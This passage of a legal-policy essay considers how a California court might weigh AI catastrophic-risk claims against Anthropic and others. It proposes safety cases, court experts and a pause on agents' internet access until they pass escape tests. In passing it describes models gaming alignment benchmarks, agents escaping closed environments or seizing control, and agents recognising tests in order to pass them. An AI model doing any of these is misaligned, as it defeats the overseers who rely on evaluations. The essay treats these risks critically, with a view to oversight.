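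Anthropic is a useful test case for the questions Johnson would have asked about CERN, because outsiders have publicly examined its safety claims. Each of the other defendants would need a separate assessment.

He asks whether the theory is too new to rely on. The AI researcher Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of how people might lose control of AI "nascent", and writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a system might try to seize control. She adds that a model can do well on alignment benchmarks because it learned in training to game them. Anthropic does worse than CERN on this question. It could answer that it relies on observed behaviour and so doesn't need a deep theory, but a company needs some theory to predict what a more capable model will do from how the last one behaved.

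Plaintiffs alleging ordinary mistakes would have specific examples. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's implications for cybersecurity, noted that the company had disclosed an eleven-month gap in its automatic filters for chemical and biological requests, which it had not noticed earlier. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Anthropic's best defence is that it published the gap itself and raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", whereas CERN's statements about the collider's safety had become more certain.

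Johnson also worried about self-deception, because physicists who had spent years on the collider had a strong motive to believe it was safe. He drew on research into cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs, and argued that it grows when a decision is hard to reverse. Simple denial is less of a concern with the leaders of AI companies, who say openly that their work could end in disaster. But they may be too ready to believe that the world is safer if they build the technology first. In a long reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends his strategy, which he calls a "race to the top", in which a company at the frontier raises standards for its rivals. Amodei also admitted some mistakes and thought it healthy for companies like his to face harsh criticism. This is more reassuring than if nobody dared to object,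 but only internal messages and testimony under oath could show what happens when safety and a release date conflict.

The concern about self-interest applies most clearly to AI, because Anthropic sells the models it assesses. It had the right to veto METR's October review, although it redacted nothing and METR changed no conclusions. Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review the misalignment assessment, and included that review in its report. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not independent either, because some of its staff have close social ties to AI companies and it shares a research centre with people from AI laboratories. Still, METR has published conclusions that Anthropic cannot have welcomed, whereas no outside reviewer with comparable access did so for CERN.

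By Johnson's method, a judge could justify an injunction on several of these answers. As with CERN, the judge would still need some reason to think the danger is real. But doubts about the assurance count for more here than in the collider case, as the formula of Toby Ord and his colleagues shows. Suppose that the risk is 0.1% if the company's argument is sound and 1% if it isn't, and that the argument has an 80% chance of being sound:

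(0.001 × 0.8) + (0.01 × 0.2) = 0.0028

The result is about 1 in 360, and most of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. These inputs are invented, as a defence lawyer would point out. But in the collider case, several separate arguments gave reasons to set the 1% figure very low, while nobody has established how low it should be for AI.

### Orders short of a freeze

California's test for a preliminary injunction is easier for the nonprofits to meet than the federal one. In *Butt v. State of California* (1992), a case about a school district that had run out of money, the state's Supreme Court held that a stronger showing of harm can make up for a weaker case on the merits, as long as the plaintiff has some chance of winning. The federal ruling in *Winter* does not bind the state's judges on this point. A judge in San Francisco could therefore issue an injunction before deciding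 whether AI is likely to kill anyone, but would have good reason to choose an order that does limited damage if the fear is wrong.

**Court-appointed experts.** California's Evidence Code lets a judge appoint experts without waiting for either side to ask. The judge could let them read trade secrets under seal, which would solve much of the problem that redactions caused for METR's readers. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Two honest experts might therefore disagree, as in the Kentucky mining case. Independent experts would also be hard to find. The judge could appoint two teams, as Francesco Calogero proposed for RHIC, ideally with members from fields such as computer security and reactor safety who don't depend on AI companies for work.

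The judge could order each company to explain in writing, before it deploys a more capable model, why it believes it can keep the model under control. Engineers call this a safety case. Anthropic's August report already resembles one, since its misalignment section sets out eight main claims, the evidence for them and the limitations. As in *Heckler*, the case about altered bacteria, the judge would have to decide whether the company had dealt with the relevant dangers, not whether its claims were true. METR's criticism of the February report shows that an outsider can assess this.

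As under NEPA, a company ordered to write a safety case could produce a thorough document and carry on. Cotra warns that people are discussing how to verify safety cases before anyone has agreed on what would count as evidence. A judge who approved a bad one might also give the company a useful defence later. I suspect plaintiffs would still gain more from such an order than from most others they could realistically win, because it would force Google, Meta and SpaceX to put their reasoning on the record too.

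A judge could order a narrow pause that forbids a company to give its agents internet access until they pass a named test, such as failing to escape from a closed environment set up by outside specialists. This is similar to Plaga's proposal to raise the collider's energy in steps, and it would address the harm the plaintiffs can best prove. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that they slowed some training to improve safety, so they could not easily argue that every pause is unworkable.

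The test would need a lot of trials. If an agent makes no escape in n independent trials, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its chance of escaping on each attempt is below about 3 ÷ n. After 300 clean trials, the bound is

3 ÷ 300 = 1%

If the company then ran 500 agents, that rate would allow five escapes. The specialists would need about 300,000 clean trials to lower the bound to 1 in 100,000. The calculation also assumes that the agents behave the same way in tests as at work, and an agent that recognised the test could pass all 300,000 trials. A court could combine the test with monitoring after release, and let the company return to ask for changes when better tests appeared.

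Anyone an AI agent has already harmed could also sue for damages, though not under the law the nonprofits chose. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. The company would then pay for that risk before any catastrophe, which might leave nobody alive to collect damages. But a jury would have to estimate how close the incident had come to a catastrophe, which again requires the missing probability.

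### Should judges do this at all?

Opponents of judicial action have a good precedent in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011). Several states had asked a federal judge to cap five power companies' greenhouse gas emissions as a public nuisance. The US Supreme Court refused because Congress had already given the job of regulating those emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency, and it wrote that federal judges "lack the scientific, economic, and technological resources" of an agency. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit ended a suit by young people who wanted a national plan to phase out fossil fuels. The majority accepted that climate change had injured some of them but held that such a plan was a matter for Congress and the president.

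Neither ruling binds a California judge applying California law, and in the power-company case the Supreme Court left open whether plaintiffs could sue under state nuisance law. The bigger difference is that no American agency can yet forbid a company from training a dangerous model, though that could change. Mowshowitz describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules. A similar statute could end the nonprofits' case regardless of the evidence.

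Johnson warned that if judges turn away every case they find too technical, scientists and companies become the only judges of the risks they impose on everyone else, but if judges stop whatever they can't understand, anyone can halt a project that is complicated enough. The objection that judges lack technical competence is therefore strong against a freeze on AI development, which would require a judge to predict where the technology is going and supervise an industry for years. It is much weaker against an order to disclose evidence, answer an outside expert or keep an AI agent offline until it passes a test, because judges already give similar orders to companies whose technology they couldn't build.
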